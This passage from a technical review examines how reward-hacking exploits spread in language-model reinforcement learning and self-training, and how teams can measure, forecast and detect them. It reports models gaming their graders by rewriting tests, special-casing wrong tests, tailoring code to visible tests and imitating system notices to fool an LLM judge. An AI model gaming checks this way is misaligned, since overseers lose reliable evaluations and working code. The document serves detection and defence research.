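| Exposure | 1.70% | 0.57% |
| Expected accepted copies per step (256 answers) | 4.3 | 1.5 |

The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often than the brace, but the brace had the higher exposure and reached onset first. In two of the other tests, propensity was the misleading rate. The model imitated system notices more often than it claimed to have a proof, but the judge accepted 30% of the notices and 90% of the claims, and the claims reached onset first. In all six tests, the exploit with the highest exposure was the first to reach onset.

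The team also used exposure to predict when onset would come. In the 12 main runs that reached onset, it first came at roughly step 280/x, where x is the expected number of accepted copies per step at the start. Doubling exposure therefore roughly halved the number of steps to onset. For the brace, the fitted formula predicted onset at step 62, with a 90% window from step 33 to step 117, and onset came at step 40. All six onsets fell inside their windows, but they came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the predictions were consistently late for these more lightly contaminated models.

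The formula may hold because an exploit needs a roughly constant number of rewards before it starts to spread, though the observed number ranged from 234 to 804. Exponential growth would imply a weaker dependence on the starting rate, because each doubling of that rate would save a fixed number of steps. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure tracked onset somewhat better than a growth-time estimate of this kind, with absolute rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.73 respectively. But all the exploits that reached onset had at least 1.92 expected accepted copies per step, so the comparison provides little evidence about very rare ones.

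Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) covers a wider range of exposure rates without planting exploits in the training data. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, using a grader that secretly rewarded a particular word whenever it appeared, so exposure equaled the word's natural frequency.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
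|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" but spread only four times as fast. The inverse rule would have predicted onset for "copper" at about step 275. The two experiments used different learning rates and definitions of onset, so the rule may still hold in the setting where Lyu and colleagues fitted it, but a team shouldn't use it to extrapolate to exploits that the team has barely seen. The low starting rate of "Tuesday" delayed its spread but did not prevent it, and by step 100 it had reached 47.7% of stories and was still rising.

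### Hard prompts

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, exploits reached onset only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set. In seven pairs, an exploit reached onset on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Even exploits with 9.4 expected accepted copies per step did not grow on easy problems, while some on hard problems reached onset at a fifth of that level.

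Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. Because accepted answers were rarer on hard problems, GRPO gave each accepted exploit an advantage about 2.6 times as large on those problems as on easy ones. The two sets also drew on different sources, but the gap in acceptance remained when the team looked at one source alone.

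The same effect should appear in round-based training that keeps every accepted answer. An exploit's share of the selected set is its exposure divided by the grader's overall acceptance rate. In the worked example, the judge accepted about 21% of all answers, so the brace would grow from 2.5% of answers to about 8% of the selected set. If the judge had accepted 64% of answers, the brace would have grown only to 2.7%. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that counts an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer. This score improved predictions slightly, mainly by ranking exploits on easy problems lower.

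Easy prompts offer this protection only when an exploit can't outscore a correct answer. Prime Intellect's grader gave a bonus for a hidden word on top of the score for the ordinary task. The word spread to half of answers in 47 steps when the task was so easy that every answer earned full marks, in 38 when it was nearly impossible, and in 77 when the model could improve gradually. On the easy task, only the bonus distinguished one answer's score from another's, so a best-of-n filter would also favor answers with the word.

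Evidence from training in rounds also connects hard prompts with wrongly accepted answers. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a method that samples several answers per maths problem and trains the model to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one. Human experts rechecked the accepted answers. Among problems that yielded both an accepted and a rejected answer within two attempts, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. This rose to 35% for harder problems, which needed three or four attempts, and 49% for the hardest, which needed five to eight. Many of these errors may be lucky guesses that would not spread as an exploit does.

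### Patches and later takeovers

Blocking the exploit with the highest exposure may only delay onset. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one exploit blocked by a rule. In two of them, they blocked the exploit that had originally won. Another took its place, and onset came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In the remaining two, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the original winner won again.

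Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs. In the other run, it wrongly predicted the imitation system notice. The judge accepted answers with the notice 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all answers, so producing the notice brought almost no advantage and its frequency stayed flat.

Exposure measured at the start also does little to predict which exploit dominates at the end. In the worked example, "Thought process:" reached onset at step 50, ten steps after the brace, and had replaced it by step 300. The same thing happened in five other runs, and the later exploit always had the higher false-acceptance rate. Early in training, exploits compete mostly with failed answers, so the one that collects rewards fastest gets ahead. Once it fills most of the batch, the others compete with it, and only an exploit that the grader accepts more often can gain.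 That exploit must also still appear in the samples. In one run, the exploit with the higher acceptance rate had already vanished from the model's answers, and the first exploit remained dominant.

A team that trains in rounds should measure exposure again after each round. If one exploit has become common, the team should also watch for others with higher false-acceptance rates, even if their exposure was low at the start.

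### SimHack: predicting onset under different training recipes

Exposure describes a model and a grader, but developers also choose the prompts, their order, the number of samples and the learning rate. To study these choices, Deng and colleagues collected 325 GRPO runs on coding problems, covering 33 training recipes and models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The model could pass by writing its own weak tests in most runs, and by storing the answers to the examples in the prompt in 20 runs.

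In these experiments, the exploit's starting rate alone did not determine onset, defined here as the step at which exploits reach half of all answers. A model with a higher starting rate could take longer to get there. With the same starting model, onset changed considerably with the recipe, and it also varied between repeated runs of one recipe.

Their simulator, SimHack, predicts onset without training the model. It tracks only the probability that each prompt will produce a correct answer, an exploit or some other failure. It works as follows:

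1. The team samples the starting model many times on every prompt and records the share of each outcome. SimHack stores these shares as two log-odds per prompt, log(correct/other) and log(exploit/other).
2. At each simulated step, it takes the prompts that the recipe would use and draws the planned number of outcomes from their current probabilities.
3. It gives each outcome the advantage that GRPO would.
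4. It calculates an update for every prompt, g = A × Δ + b, where Δ is the total change in that prompt's log-odds so far. A strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the scored outcomes of the whole batch, so an exploit rewarded on one prompt can become more likely on others.
5. It averages g with recent updates, scales the result by the learning rate, adds it to Δ and converts the new log-odds back into probabilities.

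Deng and colleagues fitted the parameters behind A and b to ten real training runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then predicted onset for eight recipes for the larger model, with 100 simulations each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Five real runs of each target recipe predicted the median onset of five other real runs less accurately, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Onset varies so much between repeats that five runs are a small sample.

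The average error slightly overstates accuracy. For one recipe, both methods have an error of exactly zero, probably because the exploit never reached half of the answers and the team's scoring assigns the final step to all such runs. Without that recipe, SimHack's error is 12.9%. SimHack still takes little computing time, since the ten small runs took about as much as three runs of the larger model.

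### Samples per prompt and prompt order

Deng and colleagues found that drawing more answers per prompt led to earlier onset. A larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit, which training can then reinforce. However, their recipes kept the number of prompts fixed, so a run with 64 answers per prompt used four times as many answers per step as one with 16. Onset after fewer steps therefore does not necessarily mean onset after fewer total answers.

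To measure how sampling affects the data in round-based training, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with a zero and counted how often the model produced an answer that matched the false reference. The rate was 4.3% with two samples per problem and 28.1% with 16. Given the rate for two samples, the best-of-n formula predicts a similar 29.6% for 16. After four rounds on the corrupted data, the model trained with 16 samples still scored higher on maths benchmarks (19.1%) than the one trained with two (12.7%), which had fewer examples to learn from.

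Prompt order also affected onset in the coding runs. Starting with the easiest prompts, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders, probably because the hard prompts then come together at the end, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. In real training, four orders chosen with SimHack delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders, and raised the share of correct solutions before onset by a relative 4.7%. Only one of the four standard orders was random, so the improvement over ordinary shuffling may differ.

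In a round-based loop, the order of prompts within a round can't affect which answers the model samples, because the model generates the whole batch before training on any of it. The corresponding choice is which prompts to put in which round. Saving the hardest problems for the last round would recreate the conditions that made onset earlier in the coding runs.

### How the two predictions fit together

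Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would win in every main run of Lyu and colleagues, while Deng and colleagues found starting rates unreliable as predictors. These results are compatible because Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run, while Deng and colleagues' coding runs compared the spread of one exploit under different recipes. Within a run, all exploits share the same prompts, sample size and learning rate, so differences in exposure largely determine which one gets ahead. In the coding runs, the loophole stayed the same, so the starting rate varied in much the same way as exposure, but the recipes changed how quickly a given exposure led to growth.

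The results of Lyu and colleagues agree with this. High exposure on easy problems did not lead to onset, and a change in the fine-tuning data made their timing formula predict onset too late. The two teams also used different thresholds for onset, and the time an exploit takes to go from a five-point rise to half of all answers depends less on its starting rate than on how it competes with correct answers.

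A team could use exposure to decide which flaw in a grader to fix first and a simulator to compare training plans. SimHack is harder to use, however, because it needs earlier runs on the same prompts and a detector for the exploit. A team must therefore already have watched the problem develop at a smaller scale. The published version also simulates GRPO's update, so a loop trained on selected answers would need a version that simulates a different update.

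### How contaminated data raises exposure

Self-training usually starts from a model already trained on other data, and that data can give the model its initial propensity to exploit. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, a successful rewrite of the test always passes, so contaminated data affects exposure almost entirely through propensity. When they trained eight models directly with GRPO, without the contaminated data, only two learned to exploit the grader.

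A rough calculation shows why exploits in 1.2% of the fine-tuning data could be enough to set off others. With 32 prompts per step and eight answers to each, a model that copied the exploits at that rate would produce about three accepted exploits per step. That is above 1.92, the lowest level at which any exploit took off in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues. The true number was probably lower, since the models' measured exploit rate after fine-tuning was close to zero.

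The contaminated data affected some models more than others. Llama-3.1-8B's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models remained below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each, with exploits making up 5%, 10% or 20%. Exploits spread later in all three models when the share was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached an exploit rate of about 80% with every share, so the share affected only the timing for that model. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and around 50% with the higher ones. GRPO had brought the same model to about 60% without any prior fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning on a few hundred exploits among many correct solutions does not always lead to more exploitation than skipping fine-tuning.

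A team therefore can't infer a model's propensity to exploit from the share of exploits in the training data. It has to measure the fine-tuned model, and an exploit rate close to zero in ordinary samples doesn't rule out later growth.

### Small models, known exploits and planted habits

The central experiment on exposure used one small model, one training method and short maths answers. Its exploits took over whole responses, so they were easy to detect and competed directly. An exploit that can accompany an otherwise correct answer might behave differently. For example, Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding a word associated with correct reasoning led to a plateau, while rewarding one associated with bad reasoning made accuracy collapse.

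Measuring exposure also requires a list of exploits to test, and their wording must match what the model produces. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for a particular string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for that kind of exploit. Models may also move to a related exploit that is not on the list. In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, a model that had learned to rewrite tests in the arithmetic puzzles began to tailor its code to the visible tests on a separate coding benchmark. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share tailored in this way rose from 3% to 38%.

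False acceptance may change during training too. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If the grader accepted an exploit at these average rates, exposure would more than double even if the model produced the exploit no more often.

The planted habits are the biggest difference from ordinary training. In the unseeded controls of Lyu and colleagues, no exploit took off within 300 steps. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding problems very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. These results are reassuring for short GRPO runs, but less so for large rounds of filtering. At the natural rate of 19 exploits in 174,760 answers, a round with 65,536 answers would contain about seven. If best-of-32 filtering selected all seven, they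 would make up 0.35% of the selected set, about 30 times their original rate. GRPO would need hundreds of steps to sample as many answers, and the model would change during those steps.

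## Counting an exploit in raw samples and in selected data

Once a team can describe an exploit, it can count how often the exploit appears and watch whether the number grows. The team can measure this tail frequency in all the model's outputs or only in the highest-scoring ones. To find an exploit that appears in one output in a thousand, a team may have to read 3,000 raw outputs but fewer than 50 of the highest-scoring ones.

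### How many outputs to read

If a model produces an exploit with probability p and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing at least one case in N samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1%, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once is 63% in 1,000 samples and 95% in 3,000. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/p samples, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of an exploit that nobody has seen. If N samples contain no case, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3/N, so a team that reads 300 answers and finds nothing can be fairly sure that the rate is below 1%. The team can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which best-of-64 filtering could raise to 98% in two rounds.

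A single sighting leaves the rate very uncertain. One case in 3,000 samples is compatible with any rate from about one in 120,000 to one in 540. Small counts are also poor evidence of growth. Suppose a team finds three cases in one round and six in the same number of samples from the next. Even if the rate had not changed, the later round would have six or more of the nine cases about a quarter of the time. To detect a doubling four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs enough samples to expect about 19 cases in the earlier round. At a rate of 0.1%, that means about 19,000 samples from each round.

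Samples of that size are easier to get when training in rounds than in online reinforcement learning. A round with 2,048 prompts and 32 answers per prompt yields 65,536 answers, all from the same model. Lyu and colleagues' GRPO runs produced 256 answers per step, so collecting 19,000 would take about 74 steps, and the model would change throughout. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the rare word "ocean" spread to half of all stories in fewer steps than that.

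The formulas only work if the samples are independent, and several answers to the same prompt usually aren't. Suppose an exploit appears in 10% of answers to one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, so its overall rate is 0.1%. A team that reads one answer to each of 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of finding a case. If it reads 64 answers to each of 47 prompts, also about 3,000 answers, the chance is only 38%, because often none of the 47 prompts will be one where the exploit appears. For counts of stock phrases, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends calculating uncertainty over whole conversations or tasks instead of individual sentences.

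### Why selected answers reveal more

Under best-of-64 filtering, an exploit that always gets the top score and starts at 0.1% of raw samples makes up 6.2% of the selected set. A team needs to read 47 selected answers for a 95% chance of finding the exploit, while reading 47 random raw answers would give a chance of less than 5%.

The 47 selected answers come from 47 × 64 = 3,008 raw ones, so both cases need the same amount of sampling. Checking the selected data means reading fewer answers, because the grader has already scored all 3,008 and put any exploit at the top of its group. This matters when a careful check takes a lot of resources, as it did with the gold judge of Yang and colleagues.

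How much selection helps depends on the rule and on how often the model succeeds honestly:

| What the team reads | Exploit's share | Answers needed for a 95% chance of one case | Answers per round needed to detect a doubling of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | 0.1% | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| Best-of-64, exploit always wins | 6.2% | 47 | 300 |
| Best-of-64, noisy selection with a weight of 4 for the exploit | 0.38% | 780 | 4,800 |
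| Pass/fail, 40% of answers correct | 0.25% | 1,200 | 7,500 |
| Pass/fail, hard prompts with 1% of answers correct | 9.1% | 32 | 240 |

With a pass/fail grader, a team should therefore start with accepted answers to the prompts that the model almost always fails, because few correct answers will be mixed in with any exploits there. When nearly every answer passes, selection barely raises the share of exploits. In the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, about 97% of o4-mini's solutions passed, so exploits were almost as common before filtering as after. Even so, a random sample of 250 of the 15,599 kept solutions would have had a 95% chance of including at least one exploit.

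Counting in the selected set can also reveal an exploit before the model trains on the data. In the best-of-64 example, a team that reads 47 answers from the first selected set will probably find the exploit while the model still produces it only once in a thousand attempts. If the team waits for the second set, almost all of the answers in that set will already use the exploit.

Slower growth leaves more time. In the earlier pass/fail example, the exploit's odds double each round, so it takes ten rounds to grow from 0.1% to half of all outputs. A team reading 1,000 raw answers per round would expect to see one case at the start and eight after three rounds. If the exploit weren't spreading, a jump from one to eight would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the team could detect the spread seven rounds before the exploit reaches half of all outputs.

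If a pattern is more common among selected answers than among raw answers to the same prompts, the grader is giving higher scores to the pattern or to something that accompanies it. The comparison has to be made within prompts, because a pattern that appears mainly on easy prompts will be over-represented in the selected set even if it has no effect on the scores. This comparison doesn't show whether the pattern is bad, since correct reasoning should also become more common after selection.

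### Counting by context

An overall count can hide growth confined to one kind of prompt. Suppose a pattern occurs in 0.1% of all responses, then becomes ten times as common in responses to one kind of prompt, which make up 2.5% of the total. The overall rate rises by only 22.5%. A team would need about 270,000 responses from each period to detect that rise reliably, but about 1,000 would be enough if they all came from the affected kind of prompt.

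Wu and colleagues suggest calculating the share of responses that contain a pattern for each model, language and subject area. They propose a second rate that counts a response only if a reader judges at least one use of the pattern unnecessary or inappropriate. This takes more work than matching words, but word matching alone can't distinguish a technical term that a text needs to repeat from a meaningless habit.

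Longer responses can also produce a false rise. If a word appears once in 100,000 words and the average answer grows from 200 words to 400, the share of answers containing it rises from about 0.2% to 0.4%, even though the number of uses per thousand words stays the same. Answers often change length during training, so Wu and colleagues recommend reporting length alongside the count.

The choice of denominator also matters for exploits. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on a separate coding benchmark, they counted exploits as a share of solutions that passed the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed every test would have had an exploit rate of zero. But the rate they used can rise just because correct solutions have become rarer. A team that also tracks exploits as a share of all outputs can tell whether the model is producing more of them.

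### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented example of a rare habit spreading through a major developer's training process. Over several generations, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit was stylistic rather than a form of cheating, since the models still answered users' questions and a single "little goblin" did no harm. But a reward favoured the habit, and OpenAI then reused outputs containing it as training data. An exploit could spread in the same way.

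OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so the company began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

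With GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed a larger increase. This time OpenAI broke the count down by context and found that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select to make ChatGPT playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

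The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words. This within-prompt comparison, the method described above, identified the cause once someone knew which words to check.

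The habit had also spread beyond Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. When two rates grow in proportion, each context's share of the total stays the same. The 66.7% figure therefore helped OpenAI find the source, but a team needs the rate in each context over time to see whether a habit is spreading.

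Exploits can also be linked across contexts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides some evidence of this from coding problems. It describes GRPO training under one system prompt, with an added penalty that kept the model's responses under a default prompt close to those of the original model. Although the penalty applied only to the default prompt, it reduced exploits to almost zero under all four prompts tested, including the one used for training.

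OpenAI describes the spread of goblins in model outputs as a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contained creatures. The model then produced more of them, and some of its outputs became supervised fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habitual, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

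The evidence that reused data caused the spread is weaker than the evidence that the reward did. OpenAI found the words in the data but does not report training a version of the model without those examples, so it is unclear how much the reused data contributed. Some of the spread could have come directly from reinforcement learning, because the same weights produce responses with and without the Nerdy prompt. The process also combined several training methods over successive models, unlike a simple self-training loop.

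The case is a discouraging example of early warning. OpenAI found the problem because people noticed it, first with GPT-5.1, again with GPT-5.4, and again when employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. No falling evaluation score or unusual training metric had revealed it. A 175% rise should be easy to distinguish from noise at ChatGPT's volume of responses, but nobody had been tracking those words, and when someone did count them, the rise seemed too trivial to pursue.

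OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. But the delay also affected GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it was never released with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a temporary fix. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard coded anti goblin bias from OpenAI*, the instruction made an exception for creatures that were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, and at least one user reported that goblins kept appearing after the update.

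### Forecasting rarer events from observed ones

If an exploit hasn't appeared in a small sample, a team may still want to know whether it will appear in a much larger one. The 3/N bound gives only a worst case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast this. The method uses the probability that each prompt would produce the behaviour, rather than just whether it did. That probability can be well above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the sample.

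The method has four steps:

1. The team estimates the probability p of the behaviour for each of its test prompts. It can calculate this directly if the behaviour is a specific piece of text, or sample many answers per prompt.
2. It converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
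4. It extends the line to a smaller share of prompts, such as one in 100,000, and converts the score there back into a probability.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of many distributions approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, which makes the relationship in step 3 approximately linear.

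For example, suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 0.01% (10^−4) for the top prompt in 100 and 0.1% (10^−3) for the top prompt in 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the exponent by 0.75, and extending the line does the same for each further tenfold increase. The forecast is 10^−2.25, or 0.56%, for the top prompt in 10,000, and about 2% for the top prompt in 100,000. On a prompt with a 2% rate, best-of-64 would select an exploit that always wins about 73% of the time.

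Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and compared them with the results for up to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single riskiest prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been much further off.

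These errors are large, but a simpler method did worse. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest ten, gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. For early warning, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method of Jones and colleagues.

Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment, the team estimated each prompt's probability from 100 to 500 sampled answers, which is closer to how a developer would measure an exploit with many possible wordings. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases. Sampling that many answers per prompt takes a lot of compute,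 though self-training already samples dozens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes reducing the compute by sampling from an altered model that produces unwanted outputs more often, then correcting for the alteration.

The forecasts also depend on the small sample of prompts resembling the large one. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), they can be much too low if the large sample contains a rare kind of prompt that the small one lacks. For all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model to make its risks easier to forecast. In two small experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

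In self-training, a team could use this kind of forecast to estimate from a pilot of 1,000 prompts whether a full round of 100,000 is likely to include some on which an exploit is common. It can't predict the exploit's frequency several rounds later, because it is only valid if the model stays the same. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability as a live indicator of how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour. This could reveal a rise before any exploit appears in the samples, but they didn't test it on a model during training.

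### When the selected set contains no exploits

Counting exploits in selected data can miss a spreading exploit, because a model's propensity to exploit can rise even when its training data contains no exploits. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one such case.

They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini coding problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which counted as the exploit. The experiment then had three steps:

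1. They sampled answers with a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. The model used the exploit 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten answers per problem, kept an honest one where possible, and removed any remaining exploits.
3. They fine-tuned the same model on the honest answers, but without the system prompt that had encouraged exploits.

The trained model used the exploit significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same type. Training on the same honest answers with the system prompt kept in the data made the exploit less common, as one would expect.

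The final dataset had only 146 examples, so they could check much of it by hand. They found and removed two or three exploits that a language-model judge had missed. A few undetected exploits are therefore unlikely to explain the effect. The effect had also first appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so identifying exploits required no judge.

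They attribute this to the reasoning, which sometimes focused on the tests even though the answers were honest. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In their account, fine-tuning taught the model to think this way without being asked, which could lead to an exploit on another problem. They didn't test this explanation by fine-tuning on answers without reasoning.

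The result also depended on the starting model. After training on GPT-4o mini's answers, GPT-4o used the exploit more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already used it often, did so less. In the comments on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, one reader suggested that a model that already considers exploits has little to learn from the reasoning, so the honest answers have the greater effect. In every model, removing the system prompt still led to more exploits than keeping it.

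A count in the selected set would have missed the exploit completely, even if the team had read every example, because the exploit never appeared there. Counting exploits in raw samples from the newly trained model would have revealed the rise, as long as the team sampled with an ordinary prompt. A team that removes known exploits from its data should therefore not rely on the filtered file for its counts, because the filter reduces them to zero.

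The same kind of filtering worked for Khalifa and colleagues. After they removed exploits from the fine-tuning data, their model almost never used any, and its true success rate reached about 78%, the highest in any of their conditions. One likely reason for the difference is that they had not told o4-mini, which wrote the solutions, to pass the tests at any cost, so the honest solutions may have contained less reasoning about exploits.

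Evidence from GPT-4o mini suggests that training on honest examples makes exploits less common when the loop samples and trains with the same prompt. The danger arises when developers use a special prompt to get better answers, then remove it for training so that the model learns to perform well without it. If that prompt also pushes the model towards exploits, the trained model may keep the tendency even if a filter removes every exploit from the data. The three researchers say that this is almost certainly not why today's leading models exploit their graders.

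In a related result, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that fine-tuning on synthetic documents about reward hacking changed how often models hacked. Most of the change came within the first 64 training steps, or about 59 million tokens. A team could also count reasoning or documents that discuss exploits, but these counts are harder to interpret because a model may notice a faulty test and still decide to solve the problem properly.

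### Only recognizable exploits can be counted

The main limit of tail frequency is that a team can count only the exploits it can recognize. In the arithmetic puzzles, the model is supposed to fill in only the missing expression. Every exploit changes something else, either the test or the puzzle's numbers or target, so an automatic comparison with the original files finds them all. On the separate coding benchmarks, Khalifa and colleagues needed a language model to distinguish exploits from ordinary bugs. Its agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

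A rare exploit can be impossible to track even with a fairly accurate detector. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 10,000 raw answers with an exploit rate of 0.1% will produce about 100 false detections and 10 real ones. Doubling the exploit rate raises total detections from about 110 to 120, a difference that could easily be noise. The problem is smaller in the best-of-64 selected set, where 1,000 answers would produce about 62 real detections and nine false ones. But a detector that misses one wording of the exploit will miss it in either set.

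Searching for every pattern that has become more common produces false alarms. If a team tests 10,000 words for a rise, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 500 will seem to have risen by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another. To find problems that nobody has named, OpenAI has used language models to look for misbehaviour in conversations where users' mood worsened. Such a search must produce a description specific enough to match against samples before a team can count how often the problem occurs.

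## Probing the model for an exploit it rarely produces

The count of an exploit stays at zero until it appears in a sample, so researchers use probes to try to measure the model's tendency towards it sooner. They can start the model on a line of reasoning that leads towards the exploit, then correct for how unlikely the model was to start that way. They can also show the model a finished exploit and ask about it, or examine the model's internal activity before it answers. In experiments, probes have detected a rising trend while an exploit was still uncommon, but their estimates of its current rate have been wrong by factors of up to 100,000.

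### How importance sampling works

Suppose that in one of every 100,000 attempts, a model starts its reasoning with a remark about how the checker works, and that 20% of those attempts end in an exploit. The model then produces two exploits per million attempts, and ordinary sampling would need about 1.5 million attempts for a 95% chance of finding one.

Importance sampling takes the opening words from another source, the proposal, which writes such remarks much more often. The model then continues from each opening. Exploits now appear far too often, so each one counts only in proportion to how likely the model was to write that opening itself:

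p̂ = (1/m) Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here m is the number of openings and yᵢ is the i-th one. Eᵢ is 1 if its continuation was an exploit and 0 if not. The opening yᵢ has probability p(yᵢ) under the model and q(yᵢ) under the proposal.

If the proposal writes the remark half the time, 1,000 openings will include about 500 remarks and lead to about 100 exploits. Each exploit counts as 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000, or two in a million. This estimate is correct, and it takes 1,000 attempts instead of 1.5 million.

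The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every opening that the model can, but any single estimate may be far off. Suppose the same model also exploits by accident. In 10% of attempts it begins by planning to handle the example cases, and 0.3% of those attempts end with a program that only works on the examples. This adds 300 exploits per million attempts, so the true rate is 302 per million. If the proposal produces this kind of opening only once in 100,000 tries, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will stay at two per million, about 150 times too low. If one does appear and leads to an exploit, it will have a weight of 0.1/0.00001 = 10,000. Divided by the 1,000 samples, that raises the estimate to about 10, which is impossible for a probability.

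### Openings from a donor model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used importance sampling to find inputs that trigger a particular rare token. EleutherAI applied the method to whole lines of reasoning. Each of EleutherAI's coding problems has a test program with one deliberate flaw, such as accepting any submission that contains a certain comment, and the prompts contain hints about the flaw. A second test program without the flaw checks whether a submission is actually correct. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on 14 types of exploit, saved checkpoints along the way, and measured how often the model used types that were not in its training data.

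To get the openings, the team used a method it calls reasoning interpolation:

1. It fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. These exploits were of the types it wanted to monitor.
2. It let the donor reason before answering. The donor still exploited successfully in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed that it intended to.
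3. It gave the first few words of that reasoning to the model under study, let the model finish, and applied the formula.

The donor never trained on reasoning, so its openings should remain close to what the original model would write. At the first checkpoint, the model under study would have written a typical five-word opening from the donor about once in seven million attempts, compared with about once in three trillion for openings that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. The donor's openings also led to exploits more often, 4.1% of the time compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

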